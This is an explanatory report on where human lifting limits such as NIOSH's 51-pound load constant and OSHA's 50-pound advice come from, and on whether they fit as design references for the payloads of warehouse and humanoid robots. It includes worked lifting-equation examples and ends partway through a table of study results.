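# Human lifting limits and workplace exposure limits as design references for autonomous industrial robots

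## Background: safety limits, standards and robot payloads

Industrial robots now lift and carry goods that warehouse and factory workers used to handle, and their makers state each machine's maximum load. For warehouse robots, this is often 50 pounds (about 23 kg). Boston Dynamics' *Automate Trailer and Container Unloading* lists 50 pounds for Stretch, a wheeled, one-armed robot that unloads trucks. MIT EECS's *Robots that spare warehouse workers the heavy lifting* reports that the Pickle Robot Company's unloading robots handle boxes up to the same weight. *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* (Loupia, 2026) gives the same limit for Digit 5, a two-legged robot, at its launch.

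The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces federal workplace safety rules, sets no limit on how much a person may lift, as it told a member of the public who wrote to ask. People commonly call 50 pounds the OSHA lifting limit, but the nearest official number is 51 pounds, which a different agency chose to protect human backs. Robots don't face that risk of injury. Whether the number makes sense as a target for a machine depends on what kind of rule it comes from and whom that rule protects.

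### Regulations, recommendations and consensus standards

A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency issues under powers granted by statute, and the agency can penalize those who break it. OSHA's lockout/tagout rule, for example, requires employers to shut off and secure a machine's energy supply before workers service it, whether the machine is a robot arm or a metal press. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but OSHA's *Robotics* lists general rules that apply to them, including those on machine guarding, noise and walking surfaces. Some states run their own safety programs with OSHA's approval. These programs must be at least as effective as the federal one and may be stricter, so the same robot can be subject to different rules in different states.

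The word "standard" can mean a legal requirement or a voluntary one. OSHA calls its regulations "standards", and the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to comply with them, as the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology's *What is the so-called “General Duty Clause” promulgated by OSHA?* explains. Engineers also work to "standards" from private bodies, which no law obliges them to follow. Some OSHA publications aren't binding either. The agency's interpretation letters answer questions about existing requirements but, in OSHA's words, "cannot create additional employer obligations", so a number in one of these letters has no legal force by itself.

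The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends limits, but it cannot enforce them. Its best-known product in this field is a lifting equation, which starts from a load constant of 51 pounds (23 kg), the weight meant for a lift under ideal conditions. The equation reduces that weight for factors such as twisting, frequent lifting or a poor grip to give the recommended weight limit for a particular task. OSHA describes the manual that contains the equation as "only voluntary guidelines".

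Consensus standards come mostly from outside government. Industry, experts and officials agree on a technical text and publish it through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Any member body interested in a subject has the right to join the committee that handles it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves standards for the United States and requires their sponsors to reaffirm or revise them about every five years. Neither ISO nor ANSI inspects workplaces or issues fines.

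The central consensus standard for robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, surrounding equipment and safeguards. The Robotic Industries Association, an American trade group, adopted the 2011 edition as ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of OSHA's manual for its inspectors. ISO published a new edition of Part 2 in 2025. OSHA's robotics page still lists the 2012 American standard, with a note that such documents are "NOT OSHA regulations".

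Robot makers help write these standards. Shelton (2026), a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company and partners like Boston Dynamics were developing "industry-led safety standards" for workplace robots. This is normal practice. The firms know the machines better than any regulator does, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

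A consensus standard is voluntary until a law or, more routinely, a contract makes it binding. Employers typically require R15.06 in their contracts with the integrator, the firm that installs a robot and builds the workstation around it. OSHA adds that someone must then verify compliance, usually when the customer accepts the finished system on site.

### The general duty clause

Voluntary standards also gain weight through one short passage of the 1970 Act. Section 5(a)(1), the general duty clause, requires each employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses the clause only where none of its own standards covers the hazard. To make a citation hold, OSHA (2003) explains, the agency must prove four things:

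1. There was a hazard in the workplace, the employer failed to remove it, and the employer's own workers faced it.
2. The hazard was a recognized one.
3. It was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. A feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

The test grew out of court rulings and decisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the tribunal that hears employers' challenges. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* gives the test's difficulty as one reason these citations are such a small share of OSHA's yearly total.

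Consensus standards can bear on two of the elements, recognition and feasibility. A hazard can be recognized by the employer, the industry or both, as National Law Review notes, so OSHA may still prove recognition against an employer who never considered the hazard if the rest of the industry had. Feasibility is harder for OSHA to prove. When the agency writes an ordinary standard, it shows once that a workable fix exists, and an employer who later contests a citation has to explain why the fix would not work. Under the general duty clause, OSHA must prove feasibility in every case. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* reports the agency's position that it can rely on consensus standards to show both that a hazard is recognized and how an employer might reduce it.

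Suppose a warehouse lets people walk beside a two-legged robot that could topple onto them. No OSHA standard specifically addresses falling robots, though a lawyer might argue that the general machine-guarding rule covers them. If it does not, OSHA would have to show that workers came within reach of a fall, that the industry knew about the danger, that a robot of that weight could seriously hurt someone, and that a practical fix existed, such as keeping people out of falling distance. A published standard would help show that the industry knew about the danger and that a fix existed. The lack of one would not rule out a citation, because OSHA cites the hazard itself, not the failure to use a particular remedy.

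Agility Robotics' marketing piece *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* (2025) presents the company's humanoid as built to widely known safety standards to satisfy the general duty clause. The duty belongs to the employer who uses the robot, and Agility offers help in meeting it. The clause protects only employees. It can apply when a worker has to lift dangerous loads all day, but not when a robot lifts the same loads, unless the robot endangers a person.

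### Four kinds of machine, and what "autonomous" means

The traditional industrial robot is an arm with powered joints, mounted on a fixed base, with a gripper, welding torch or other tool at the end. Many move much like a worker's arm. Others slide along straight rails and can carry heavy loads. Employers usually keep people away from these robots with fences, or with light curtains and scanners that stop the robot when someone steps in.

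A collaborative arm shares its space with people. Some collaborative systems slow down and stop as a person approaches. Others allow contact but limit its force, and these usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than the hardware is capable of. OSHA applies the word "collaborative" to the whole application, not to the arm alone, warning that even a harmless-looking robot with a 3 kg payload can end up in a very dangerous application.

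Wheeled mobile robots carry goods around a site without a driver and steer around obstacles. Stretch is roughly a mobile manipulator, which is a mobile robot with an arm on top.

ISO (2025), a draft revision of the organization's robotics vocabulary, defines a humanoid as a robot "with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". The legs matter to safety engineers because a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors and controller are working, whereas a wheeled base stays upright when its power goes off. Engineers call such a two-legged robot dynamically stable. Agility prefers the term "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators" for robots like Digit because "humanoid" can be vague, according to a staff member interviewed for Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

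Any of the four can be more or less autonomous. ISO (2021), the published vocabulary, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and treats it as a matter of degree. The draft revision also separates an automatic mode, where the robot executes programmed tasks, from an autonomous mode, where it accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention. By that distinction, an arm that repeats the same taught weld is automatic, while a robot that finds the next box in a jumbled trailer, picks a grip and plans a path is autonomous, even though a person chose the job and can stop it.

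Autonomy in this sense does not require modern AI, and some makers still limit how much their robots rely on it. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about an earlier version of Digit, Agility's chief executive Peggy Johnson said the company's robots did not rely entirely on AI. She explained that AI can hallucinate, and Agility could not let such a big, heavy machine act on a wrong answer.

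### Payload, peak and continuous

A robot's payload is the load its maker specifies it can carry. ISO uses the term "rated load" for the maximum load a robot can take in normal operating conditions without any loss of specified performance. On an arm, that figure includes the gripper, so an arm with a rated load of 25 kg and a 5 kg gripper can carry a box of up to 20 kg. ISO also defines load in terms of force and torque at a stated speed and acceleration. An arm that can hold a box in place may not be able to swing it quickly.

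Payload also depends on how long the robot must hold the load. Peak payload is what it can hold briefly, and continuous payload is what it can hold indefinitely, battery life aside. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists an "instant" payload of 50 kg (110 lb) and a "sustained" payload of 30 kg (66 lb) for its humanoid, Atlas, with 20 kg (44 lb) for a single hand. The company gives no duration for either term. Atlas runs for four hours on a charge, or two with heavy lifting, and then swaps its own battery.

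ISO's vocabulary also defines limiting load as the most a robot can take under restricted conditions without damage. This differs from peak payload and doesn't indicate how long the robot can hold the weight. A specification that gives one unlabeled number could mean any of these things. The continuous figure, which is 66 pounds for Atlas, is the fairer one to compare with human lifting, because the NIOSH equation covers lifting as regular work, not a single feat of strength.

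### Protecting the person who lifts and the people nearby

Talking about an "OSHA limit" for robots conflates two kinds of protection. NIOSH's recommended weight limit protects the person doing the lifting from back injury. If a robot takes over the lift, the limit no longer serves a purpose for that lift because nobody's back is at risk from it. The limit still applies to a worker who loads the robot by hand or drags fallen boxes out of its way.

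Fences, speed caps and safety-rated stops protect people near a machine. So do contact limits, which set the highest force or pressure that a robot may exert on a given part of the body. These measures are needed only because the machine is there, and they have little to do with lifting. In one accident described in OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled that the robot could resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. A lower payload rating would not have prevented the accident, but locking out the power or using a safeguard that blocked the restart could have.

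The weight of a load compresses the spine of a person lifting it, but when a robot carries the load, its weight matters to people nearby because it adds to the mass moving toward them. OSHA therefore advises integrators to combine the moving mass of the arm with the mass of its tool and workpiece when they calculate the highest acceptable contact speed. A weight limit alone cannot make a robot safe to stand beside, because a 50-pound load may be tolerable at one speed and dangerous at another.

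A single job can involve both protections. OSHA describes a worker who guides a robot by hand as it picks up a heavy box and places it on a truck. The robot does the lifting, which spares the worker's back, and it moves only while the worker holds down a control, which protects the worker from the robot. Noise limits, by contrast, protect anyone within earshot, and they still apply to the people who remain after a robot takes over a task.

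Humanoids make it more important to protect people nearby. When Johnson spoke to McKinsey, every humanoid had to work inside a "work cell", a waist-high barrier that kept people out. Boston Dynamics now lists "fenceless guarding" and human detection among the features of Atlas, which weighs 90 kg unloaded.

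## Where the 50-pound figure comes from and its legal status

OSHA has answered several letters asking about weight limits at work, each time saying that it has no such rule. One woman's employer required her to lift 50 to 100 pounds constantly. OSHA did not rule on whether her job was safe, explaining that the risk to the back depends not only on weight but also on how often a person lifts, how far the load is from the body, and whether the person bends or twists. It referred her to the NIOSH equation and to simpler calculators from state agencies in Ohio and Washington.

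A Mississippi woman asked OSHA about an ambulance service that tested job applicants by having them carry 160 pounds up and down five flights of stairs three times. OSHA (2004) replied with a lifting index, which is the actual load divided by the weight the NIOSH equation recommends for the task. OSHA assumed ideal conditions, for which the equation recommends 51 pounds, so the index was 160 divided by 51, or 3.1. It called this a highly stressful lift that would put nearly all workers at increased risk.

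The true risk was probably even higher. OSHA's *Back Disorders and Injuries*, a chapter of the manual for its inspectors, explains that the equation assumes very little carrying or climbing and typically underestimates the hazard of tasks that don't fit its assumptions.

In a third case, a hospital would not let a nurse return to its baby unit until she could lift and carry 50 pounds. OSHA (2014) answered that it neither required such tests nor interfered with them. It also quoted a 2007 article in the *American Journal of Nursing*, which used the NIOSH equation to set a maximum of 35 pounds for lifting patients by hand, 15 pounds less than the hospital required the nurse to lift.

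OSHA publishes the 50-pound figure only as advice. *Heavy Lifting*, an OSHA web page of safety tips for people who handle things like wire spools and junction boxes, includes the line "Limit weight you lift to no more than 50 pounds". OSHA recommends that two or more people lift anything heavier. This is the closest thing to an "OSHA lifting limit", and ignoring it does not in itself break any rule. But in a dispute under the general duty clause, OSHA could cite the page as a sign that the hazard was well known.

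### From 90 pounds to 51

Between 1930 and 1950, almost every US state passed laws limiting the weight women and children could handle, according to NIOSH's *Work Practices Guide for Manual Lifting* (1981). The laws were later ruled unconstitutional because they restricted the employment of all women and did not account for differences in strength among them. In 1962 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, suggested limits for occasional lifting that varied by age and sex, from 9.8 kg for the youngest and oldest women to 24.5 kg (54 pounds) for men aged 20 to 35.

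The equation in NIOSH's 1981 guide instead started from 40 kg (about 90 pounds), regardless of the lifter's age or sex, and reduced that weight according to the difficulty of the task.

A committee of experts that NIOSH first convened in 1985 produced a new version in 1991, with a starting weight of 23 kg (51 pounds). That looks like a drastic cut, but it mostly reflects a change in where the measurement starts. Waters, Putz-Anderson and colleagues (1993), in *Revised NIOSH equation for the design and evaluation of manual lifting tasks*, explain the change. A load strains the back more the farther it is from the body, so both versions reduce the allowed weight as that distance grows. The 1981 version assumed that a worker could hold a load as close as 15 cm, measured horizontally from the ankles. Later studies found that 25 cm was the closest distance workers commonly used if the load was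 not to bump against them. At 25 cm, the old equation already allowed only:

40 kg × 15/25 = 24 kg

For the same lift, therefore, the revision lowered the limit by only 1 kg. That reduction came from newer experiments, in which women chose lower maximum weights than women had in a 1978 study.

The revised equation protects workers better mainly because it covers more kinds of lifting, such as lifts with a twist or a poor grip. Vendors sometimes miss this. 2Lift, for example, presents the drop from 90 pounds to 51 as one reason for the improvement.

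The 51-pound (23 kg) figure also involved a good deal of judgment. Waters and colleagues describe the committee's work as a compromise between research findings and expert opinion, especially where studies conflicted or were scarce. The committee estimated that 75% of women and about 90% of men would find this weight acceptable under ideal conditions. The starting weight would have been lower if the committee had aimed to satisfy 90% of women. NIOSH replaced the 1981 guide with a manual for the new equation in 1994.

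### From 51 pounds to 50

NIOSH documented every step from 90 pounds to 51, but the step from 51 to 50 is an inference. OSHA's *Heavy Lifting* page warns about loads "heavier than about 50 pounds" without explaining how the agency chose that number. The page cites injury statistics from 2001, so OSHA wrote or updated it after NIOSH had settled on 51. OSHA most likely rounded 51 to 50, which would fit the word "about", but it may have picked 50 because it was already a familiar number.

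It is easier to show how the advice spread. West Fraser's *Heavy Lifting* (2025), a safety sheet from a wood products company, contains OSHA's sentence word for word. Occupational Health & Safety (2024), a trade magazine, also told employers to limit lifts to 50 pounds and use two people for anything heavier. CableOrganizer's *On-the-Job Ergonomics for Electrical Contractors* extends the advice to one lifter for every 50 pounds, or four people for a 200-pound object. The NIOSH equation does not support this, because it covers one person lifting alone.

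The 50-pound figure in job descriptions may have a separate source. US Social Security rules, which sort jobs by physical demand to decide disability claims, define "medium" work as lifting no more than 50 pounds at a time, with frequent lifting of up to 25. Those rules date from around 1980, before NIOSH published either version of its equation. An employer who writes "must be able to lift 50 pounds" could easily be following that older convention. That requirement is the minimum an applicant must be able to lift, as in the nurse's test, whereas a safety limit is the maximum an employer should ask a worker to lift.

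The 50-pound figure also appears in commercial shipping terms. UPS and FedEx accept US packages of up to 150 pounds but charge extra to handle those over 50. Amazon limits boxes that sellers send to its US warehouses to 50 pounds, unless a box holds a single heavier item. The companies may have considered workers' backs when they chose the threshold, but any link to the NIOSH equation is a guess.

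### The ergonomics standard that Congress repealed

OSHA once tried to regulate musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, joints, nerves and the back from causes such as heavy lifting and repetitive work. It proposed an ergonomics standard in November 1999, received more than 8,000 written comments, heard over 700 witnesses, and issued the final version in November 2000.

Even this standard did not cap the weight a person could lift. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, an employer had nothing further to do until a worker had a work-related disorder. The employer then checked the worker's job against a two-page list of risk factors, which included repetition, awkward postures and force, such as lifting more than 75 pounds at any one time. So when OSHA put a lifting weight into a binding regulation, it chose 75 pounds, not 50, and used it to decide which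 jobs needed a closer look.

The standard took effect on January 16, 2001, four days before President George W. Bush took office, and employers had until October to comply. OSHA estimated that it would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and bring $9.1 billion a year in benefits. Opponents doubted the benefits estimate. Bush (2001), in *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations*, said the standard would have cost billions "in exchange for uncertain benefits" and called it overly broad.

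Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics standard through the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting new federal regulations. The Senate voted 56–44 on March 6 and the House 223–206 the next day, largely along party lines, according to Plumbing & Mechanical's *Congress Kills OSHA Ergonomic Rules* (2001). President Bush signed the resolution on March 20, the first use of the Act to overturn a regulation. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-5* (2001), the standard had "no force or effect", and OSHA removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations.

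The repeal also limits future OSHA rules, because the Act bars an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form, or issuing a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The Act doesn't define "substantially the same." Haynes Boone's *OSHA Ergonomics Rule Repealed* (2001), a law firm's note from the day of the House vote, predicted that the repeal could effectively prevent any similar program. Finkel and Sullivan (2011), in *A Cost-Benefit Interpretation of the "Substantially Similar" Hurdle*, favor a narrower reading, under which OSHA could issue a new ergonomics rule if it had a clearly better balance of costs and benefits.

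A simple 50-pound cap would differ considerably from the 2000 standard, so OSHA might be able to defend one. But employers would almost certainly argue that it regulated the same hazard, and OSHA would risk losing years of work. OSHA has not issued a general ergonomics standard since 2000.

### How OSHA enforces lifting safety without a number

OSHA can still act on dangerous lifting through the general duty clause, and its inspectors' manual describes how to gather the evidence. The inspector checks several years of injury records for a trend, asks workers about back pain and how hard the job is, weighs the loads, measures the distances, times the lifts, and films the work for later study.

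The inspector can then put the measurements into the NIOSH equation. *Is there a maximum allowable weight that an individual can lift?* (2025), by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, confirms that OSHA has used the equation this way. According to the manual, a job needs some change if its index is above 1, and physical changes such as lifting equipment or a redesigned workstation if it is above 3. But OSHA tells inspectors that the numbers "by themselves do not identify a hazardous activity". Inspectors must also consider how many people the job has injured, and whether the employer has trained workers or tried to make the lifting easier.

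A 60-pound lift does not automatically put an employer in violation, but even a 40-pound lift may be unacceptable if the worker repeats it often. For a worker who lifts once a minute for most of a shift, the equation gives a recommended limit of about 38 pounds, even if everything else about the lift is ideal.

In the best-known recent example, OSHA cited Amazon in January 2023 under the general duty clause for ergonomic hazards at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York, pointing to frequent lifting, heavy packages, awkward postures and long hours. Amazon settled its federal ergonomics cases in December 2024, paying $145,000 and agreeing to ergonomic measures across the warehouses that federal OSHA oversees. The promised changes matter more than the payment, which was trivial for a company of Amazon's size.

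OSHA also chooses some inspections by industry. In July 2023 it began a national emphasis program for warehouses, distribution centers, mail-processing sites and parcel couriers, which lets inspectors visit without waiting for an accident or a complaint. OSHA chose these industries because of their injury rates. *OSHA Renews Warehouse National Emphasis Program Through 2031*, an article by the warehouse-cart maker CasterHQ, reproduces OSHA's figures for 2020 to 2024. General warehouses averaged 5.2 recordable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers, twice the rate for private industry as a whole, and couriers averaged 8.6.

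A renewed version of the program took effect on July 31, 2026, and OSHA announced it on August 6. It runs for five years instead of three, and ergonomics remains on the list of hazards that inspections focus on. However, AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports in *OSHA Renews Emphasis Program Targeting Warehousing, Distribution Center Operations* (2026) that OSHA dropped the requirement to screen for ergonomic hazards at every inspection, which makes the program weaker on lifting than the one it replaced. Inspectors may still look into lifting, as Western Growers' *Warehousing in Focus* (2026) tells its members.

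Some states go further than federal OSHA:

- California has had an ergonomics regulation since 1997. It applies once more than one worker doing the same job has suffered a repetitive motion injury from it.
- Minnesota has required large warehouses, meatpacking plants and health care facilities to run written ergonomics programs since 2024.
- New York has required large warehouse employers to run injury reduction programs, which include ergonomic evaluations of jobs, since June 2025.
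- Washington's voters repealed that state's ergonomics rule in 2003. Twenty years later its legislature gave the state regulator back a limited power to write rules for industries with high injury rates.

These laws require employers to find and fix risky jobs, much as the repealed federal standard would have, but none of them sets a maximum weight.

### Figures in other countries

Other authorities also choose between setting a number and imposing a general duty. ISO 11228-1, the international consensus standard on manual lifting, starts from a reference mass and reduces it for the task, much as NIOSH does. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes guideline weights. The European Union has had a directive on manual handling since 1990, and some member countries, including France, have their own numbers.

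| Text | Weight | What it applies to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIOSH lifting equation (US) | 23 kg (51 lb) | Starting weight for an ideal lift | Voluntary |
| Patient-handling limit derived from the equation (US) | 16 kg (35 lb) | Lifting patients by hand | Voluntary |
| ISO 11228-1 | 25 kg (55 lb) | Reference mass for an ideal lift | Voluntary consensus standard |
| HSE guideline weights (UK) | 25 kg for men, 16 kg for women | Loads close to the body at about waist height | Guidance |
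| Directive 90/269/EEC (EU) | None | Manual handling that risks back injury | Binding on member states |
| Labor Code (France) | 55 kg for men, 25 kg for women | Loads that workers carry by hand | Binding |

The ISO figure is the one most closely related to the American figure. *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, by Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg, describes the NIOSH equation as the basis for ISO 11228-1. Their starting weights still differ by 2 kg, because a starting weight depends partly on how much of the workforce a committee decides to protect.

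HSE uses its weights to filter out lifts that usually don't need a detailed assessment. A heavier lift may still be legal, but the employer should examine it more closely. The weights are lower in worse positions, falling to 5 kg for men and 3 kg for women when the load is at arm's length near the floor. The regulations behind this guidance are binding and set no maximum weight. They require employers to avoid hazardous manual handling where reasonably practicable, and to assess and reduce the risk from any they can't avoid.

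The EU directive works in a similar way. Employers must avoid manual handling where they can and reduce the risk where they can't. An annex lists warning signs, such as a load that is too heavy or too large, but doesn't define "too heavy". Member states can add figures when they write the directive into national law. France lets a man regularly carry more than 55 kg (121 pounds) only if an occupational doctor has found him fit for it, and never more than 105 kg. The 55 kg threshold is more than twice NIOSH's starting weight. France also keeps a lower legal maximum for women, a kind of law American states had to give up.

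## How the NIOSH lifting equation works

The 23 kg load constant is the most the NIOSH equation ever allows, and few real lifts come close to it. The equation multiplies that weight by six numbers, none larger than 1, each of which accounts for something that makes a lift harder:

RWL = LC × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

RWL is the recommended weight limit and LC is the load constant. The six multipliers cover horizontal distance (HM), vertical height (VM), distance traveled (DM), lifting to one side (asymmetry, AM), frequency (FM), and grip (coupling, CM). The applications manual by Waters and colleagues defines the RWL, a voluntary limit, as a weight that nearly all healthy workers could lift for up to eight hours without raising their risk of low back pain from lifting.

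Small difficulties compound because the equation multiplies them. If all six multipliers were 0.9, as in a fairly comfortable lift, the limit would fall to about 12 kg.

### What each multiplier measures

Four of the multipliers have formulas, with H, V and D in centimeters and A in degrees:

- HM = 25/H
- VM = 1 − 0.003|V − 75|
- DM = 0.82 + 4.5/D
- AM = 1 − 0.0032A

H is the horizontal distance from the midpoint between the ankles to the hands. A load held in front of the body acts on the spine like a weight on the end of a lever. The back muscles run close behind the spine, so they have to pull much harder than the load weighs, and their pull compresses the discs. The compression grows roughly in proportion to H, so doubling H halves the limit. Any distance under 25 cm counts as 25 cm. Beyond 63 cm the multiplier drops to zero, because people normally can't lift anything that far away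 without starting to lose their balance.

V is the height of the hands above the floor when the lift begins. The best height is 75 cm, about knuckle height for a person of average build, and the limit falls by 0.3% of its full value for every centimeter above or below that. Low lifts strain the lower back and use more energy, since the worker also has to raise their own upper body. High lifts depend on the weaker muscles of the arms and shoulders. The committee that developed the equation chose a cut of 22.5% both at floor level and at 150 cm. Waters and colleagues had experimental data supporting a cut for high lifts, but acknowledge that no direct data existed for the size of the cut at the floor.

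D is how far the load travels up or down. This multiplier has a mild effect, never falling below 0.85 within the permitted range.

A is the angle between straight ahead and the load. At 90 degrees, the formula lowers the weight limit by 29%. In the few experiments available to the committee, people chose weights 8% to 22% lower for such a lift, and their measured strength fell by 39%. The formula assumes the worker keeps both feet planted, but the same reduction applies to someone who steps around to face the load. The manual accepts this as the more protective choice.

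The frequency multiplier comes from a table. These are some of its values for lifts that begin below 75 cm:

| Lifts per minute | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or fewer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is an average over 15 minutes, so a worker who lifts ten times a minute for eight minutes and then does light work for seven counts as lifting 5.3 times a minute. The one-hour column applies only if the worker then spends at least as long on light work before lifting again. For rates up to four a minute, the committee took its values from experiments in which people chose weights they could keep lifting. For faster rates, it relied on estimates of energy use, because people tend to overestimate what they can keep up at high speed.

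The coupling multiplier is 1 for good handles and 0.9 for a poor grip, such as on a sagging bag. For a fair grip, it is 0.95 if the hands start below 75 cm and 1 otherwise.

### A 50-pound tote, step by step

Suppose a worker lifts 22.7 kg (50-pound) totes with good handles onto a conveyor, at four lifts a minute for eight hours. The worker grips each tote 30 cm above the floor and 40 cm in front of the ankles, the distance the manual's rule of thumb gives for a container 40 cm deep. The worker then raises the tote 70 cm while twisting 45 degrees.

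| Multiplier | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| HM | 25/40 | 0.625 |
| VM | 1 − 0.003 × 45 | 0.865 |
| DM | 0.82 + 4.5/70 | 0.884 |
| AM | 1 − 0.0032 × 45 | 0.856 |
| FM | Four lifts a minute, 2 to 8 hours | 0.45 |
| CM | Good handles | 1.00 |

RWL = 23 × 0.625 × 0.865 × 0.884 × 0.856 × 0.45 × 1.00 ≈ 4.2 kg (9.3 lb)

The lifting index (LI) is therefore:

LI = 22.7/4.2 ≈ 5.4

The tote weighs more than five times the equation's recommended weight limit, although no single feature of the job is extreme. The pace lowers the limit the most, followed by the reach.

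In a fully corrected layout, the tote starts at 75 cm, close to the body and straight ahead, and travels no more than 25 cm. At four lifts a minute for eight hours, the limit rises only to 10.4 kg, and the index is still 2.2. If the employer instead keeps the bad layout but cuts the work to one lift every five minutes for less than an hour, the limit is 9.4 kg and the index is 2.4.

The tote passes only when both the layout and the pace are close to ideal. If both are ideal, every multiplier is 1, the limit is the full 23 kg, and the index is 0.99. Even with a perfect layout, one lift every two minutes lowers the limit to 22.3 kg, slightly less than the tote weighs. So 50 pounds is a reasonable limit for an occasional, well-placed lift, but not for a job that consists of lifting.

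Workplace measurements support this. Waters, Baron and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, analyzed 50 lifting jobs at four industrial sites. They sorted the jobs into four groups by lifting index, and the average recommended limit in each group was between 12 and 16 pounds. They also cite a computer simulation in which 95% of possible combinations of task conditions gave limits of 20 pounds or less on average. They suggest that most lifting jobs would have an index below 1.5 if employers capped loads at 25 pounds. They call for more research on whether a single weight limit could protect most workers. Such a limit would probably be closer to 25 pounds than 50.

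### The three criteria behind the equation

The committee wanted each limit to meet criteria based on how much the lift compresses the spine, how much energy the work takes, and whether people find the weight acceptable.

The spinal criterion limits compression on the disc between the lowest lumbar vertebra and the base of the spine to 3.4 kilonewtons, about the weight of 350 kg. Part of the evidence comes from cadavers. Researchers crushed 307 sections of lower spine and found an average strength of 4.4 kilonewtons, but strength varied so much that perhaps 30% of the sections would have failed below 3.4 kilonewtons. In another set of tests, the share was under 21%.

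The committee gave more weight to studies of people at work. In one, men whose jobs involved spinal compression above 3.4 kilonewtons had a 40% higher rate of low back pain than men in jobs below that level. In a larger study of 55 jobs and 6,912 workers, back problems were 1.5 times as common in jobs between 4.5 and 6.8 kilonewtons as in jobs below 4.5. The original article had printed a figure equivalent to 18 times, an error that Waters and colleagues corrected after writing to the project's director.

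Nobody could measure these forces inside a living worker, so the studies relied on models. The committee used a simple one that treats the body as motionless. Models that include the acceleration of the load give forces 19% to 200% higher, but the committee had no injury data to compare with these higher estimates. NIOSH warned that 3.4 kilonewtons may not protect everyone, since some workplace studies found extra injuries below that level.

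The energy criterion matters most for repetitive work. The committee estimated that an average 40-year-old woman can expend at most 9.5 kilocalories a minute while lifting. The criterion limits workers to half of that rate in jobs lasting up to an hour, 40% in jobs of one to two hours, and 33%, or 3.1 kilocalories a minute, in longer jobs. The limits are 30% lower for lifts above 75 cm, because the arms cannot work as hard as the whole body.

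The evidence for this criterion is weaker. The committee reasoned that tired workers lose strength and so get hurt more easily, but it had little data connecting whole-body fatigue to injury. NIOSH thought the 9.5 figure might be too high, especially for older workers. The criterion also doesn't account for the damage that thousands of lifts may gradually do to the back of someone who never feels exhausted.

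The acceptability criterion rests on experiments in which people choose how much to lift. The typical instruction is to work as hard as you can "without straining yourself, or without becoming unusually ...". The evidence linking acceptability to injury comes from an analysis of jobs at insured companies. About a quarter of the jobs involved handling tasks that fewer than 75% of workers found acceptable, and those jobs accounted for half of the low back injuries. Their injury rate was therefore about three times that of the other jobs.

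The committee therefore aimed for weights that 75% of women would accept. The 1993 paper gives the corresponding figure for men as about 99% when it sets out the criterion, but about 90% when it describes the 23 kg lift. NIOSH objected that a 75% target for women did not treat the sexes equally. In practice the gap between men and women is smaller than it looks, because at least 90% of women would accept the equation's limit in most of the lifts that Waters and colleagues compared.

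In the experiments, an "acceptable" weight was one people were willing to lift. Waters and colleagues warn that such data may reflect tolerance of discomfort more than the risk of future back pain. Summaries often treat "acceptable" as "safe" all the same. For example, the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety's *NIOSH Lifting Equation* describes 23 kg as "safe for 75% of females and 90% of males" under ideal conditions.

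The criteria can also conflict. Moving goods in a few heavy lifts takes less energy than many light lifts but is harder on the spine. The committee generally used the lowest limit, and multiplying the factors together often made the result even lower. In one sample task, the spinal criterion allowed 24 kg, acceptability 12 kg and energy use 6 kg, while the equation gave 4 kg. Waters and colleagues consider that extra reduction useful because they doubt that any of the three criteria alone would protect every worker.

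### Does a higher index predict back pain?

NIOSH published the equation before anyone had fully tested whether workers with a higher lifting index have more back pain. Waters and colleagues made an early attempt to test this in the 1999 study of 50 jobs. They used questionnaires to ask 204 people in those jobs, and 80 people at the same sites who did little or no lifting, whether they had experienced back pain every day for a week or more in the past year. The study was cross-sectional, so it recorded pain and working conditions over the same period instead of following people over time.

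The researchers reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of back pain in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Workers whose index was between 2 and 3 had an odds ratio of 2.45 compared with people who did not lift. But only nine workers had an index of 1 or less, so the study could not show whether 1 was the right cutoff.

*Efficacy of the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation to Predict Risk* (Waters, Lu and colleagues, 2011) adds more sites to the same data, for a total of 677 workers, 125 lifting jobs and nine sites. About 40% of workers with a lifting index between 2 and 3 reported back pain, compared with 22% of workers who didn't lift. The table shows the odds ratios before and after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and attitudes to work, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Where an interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

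| Lifting index | Workers | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting job | 117 | 1 | 1 |
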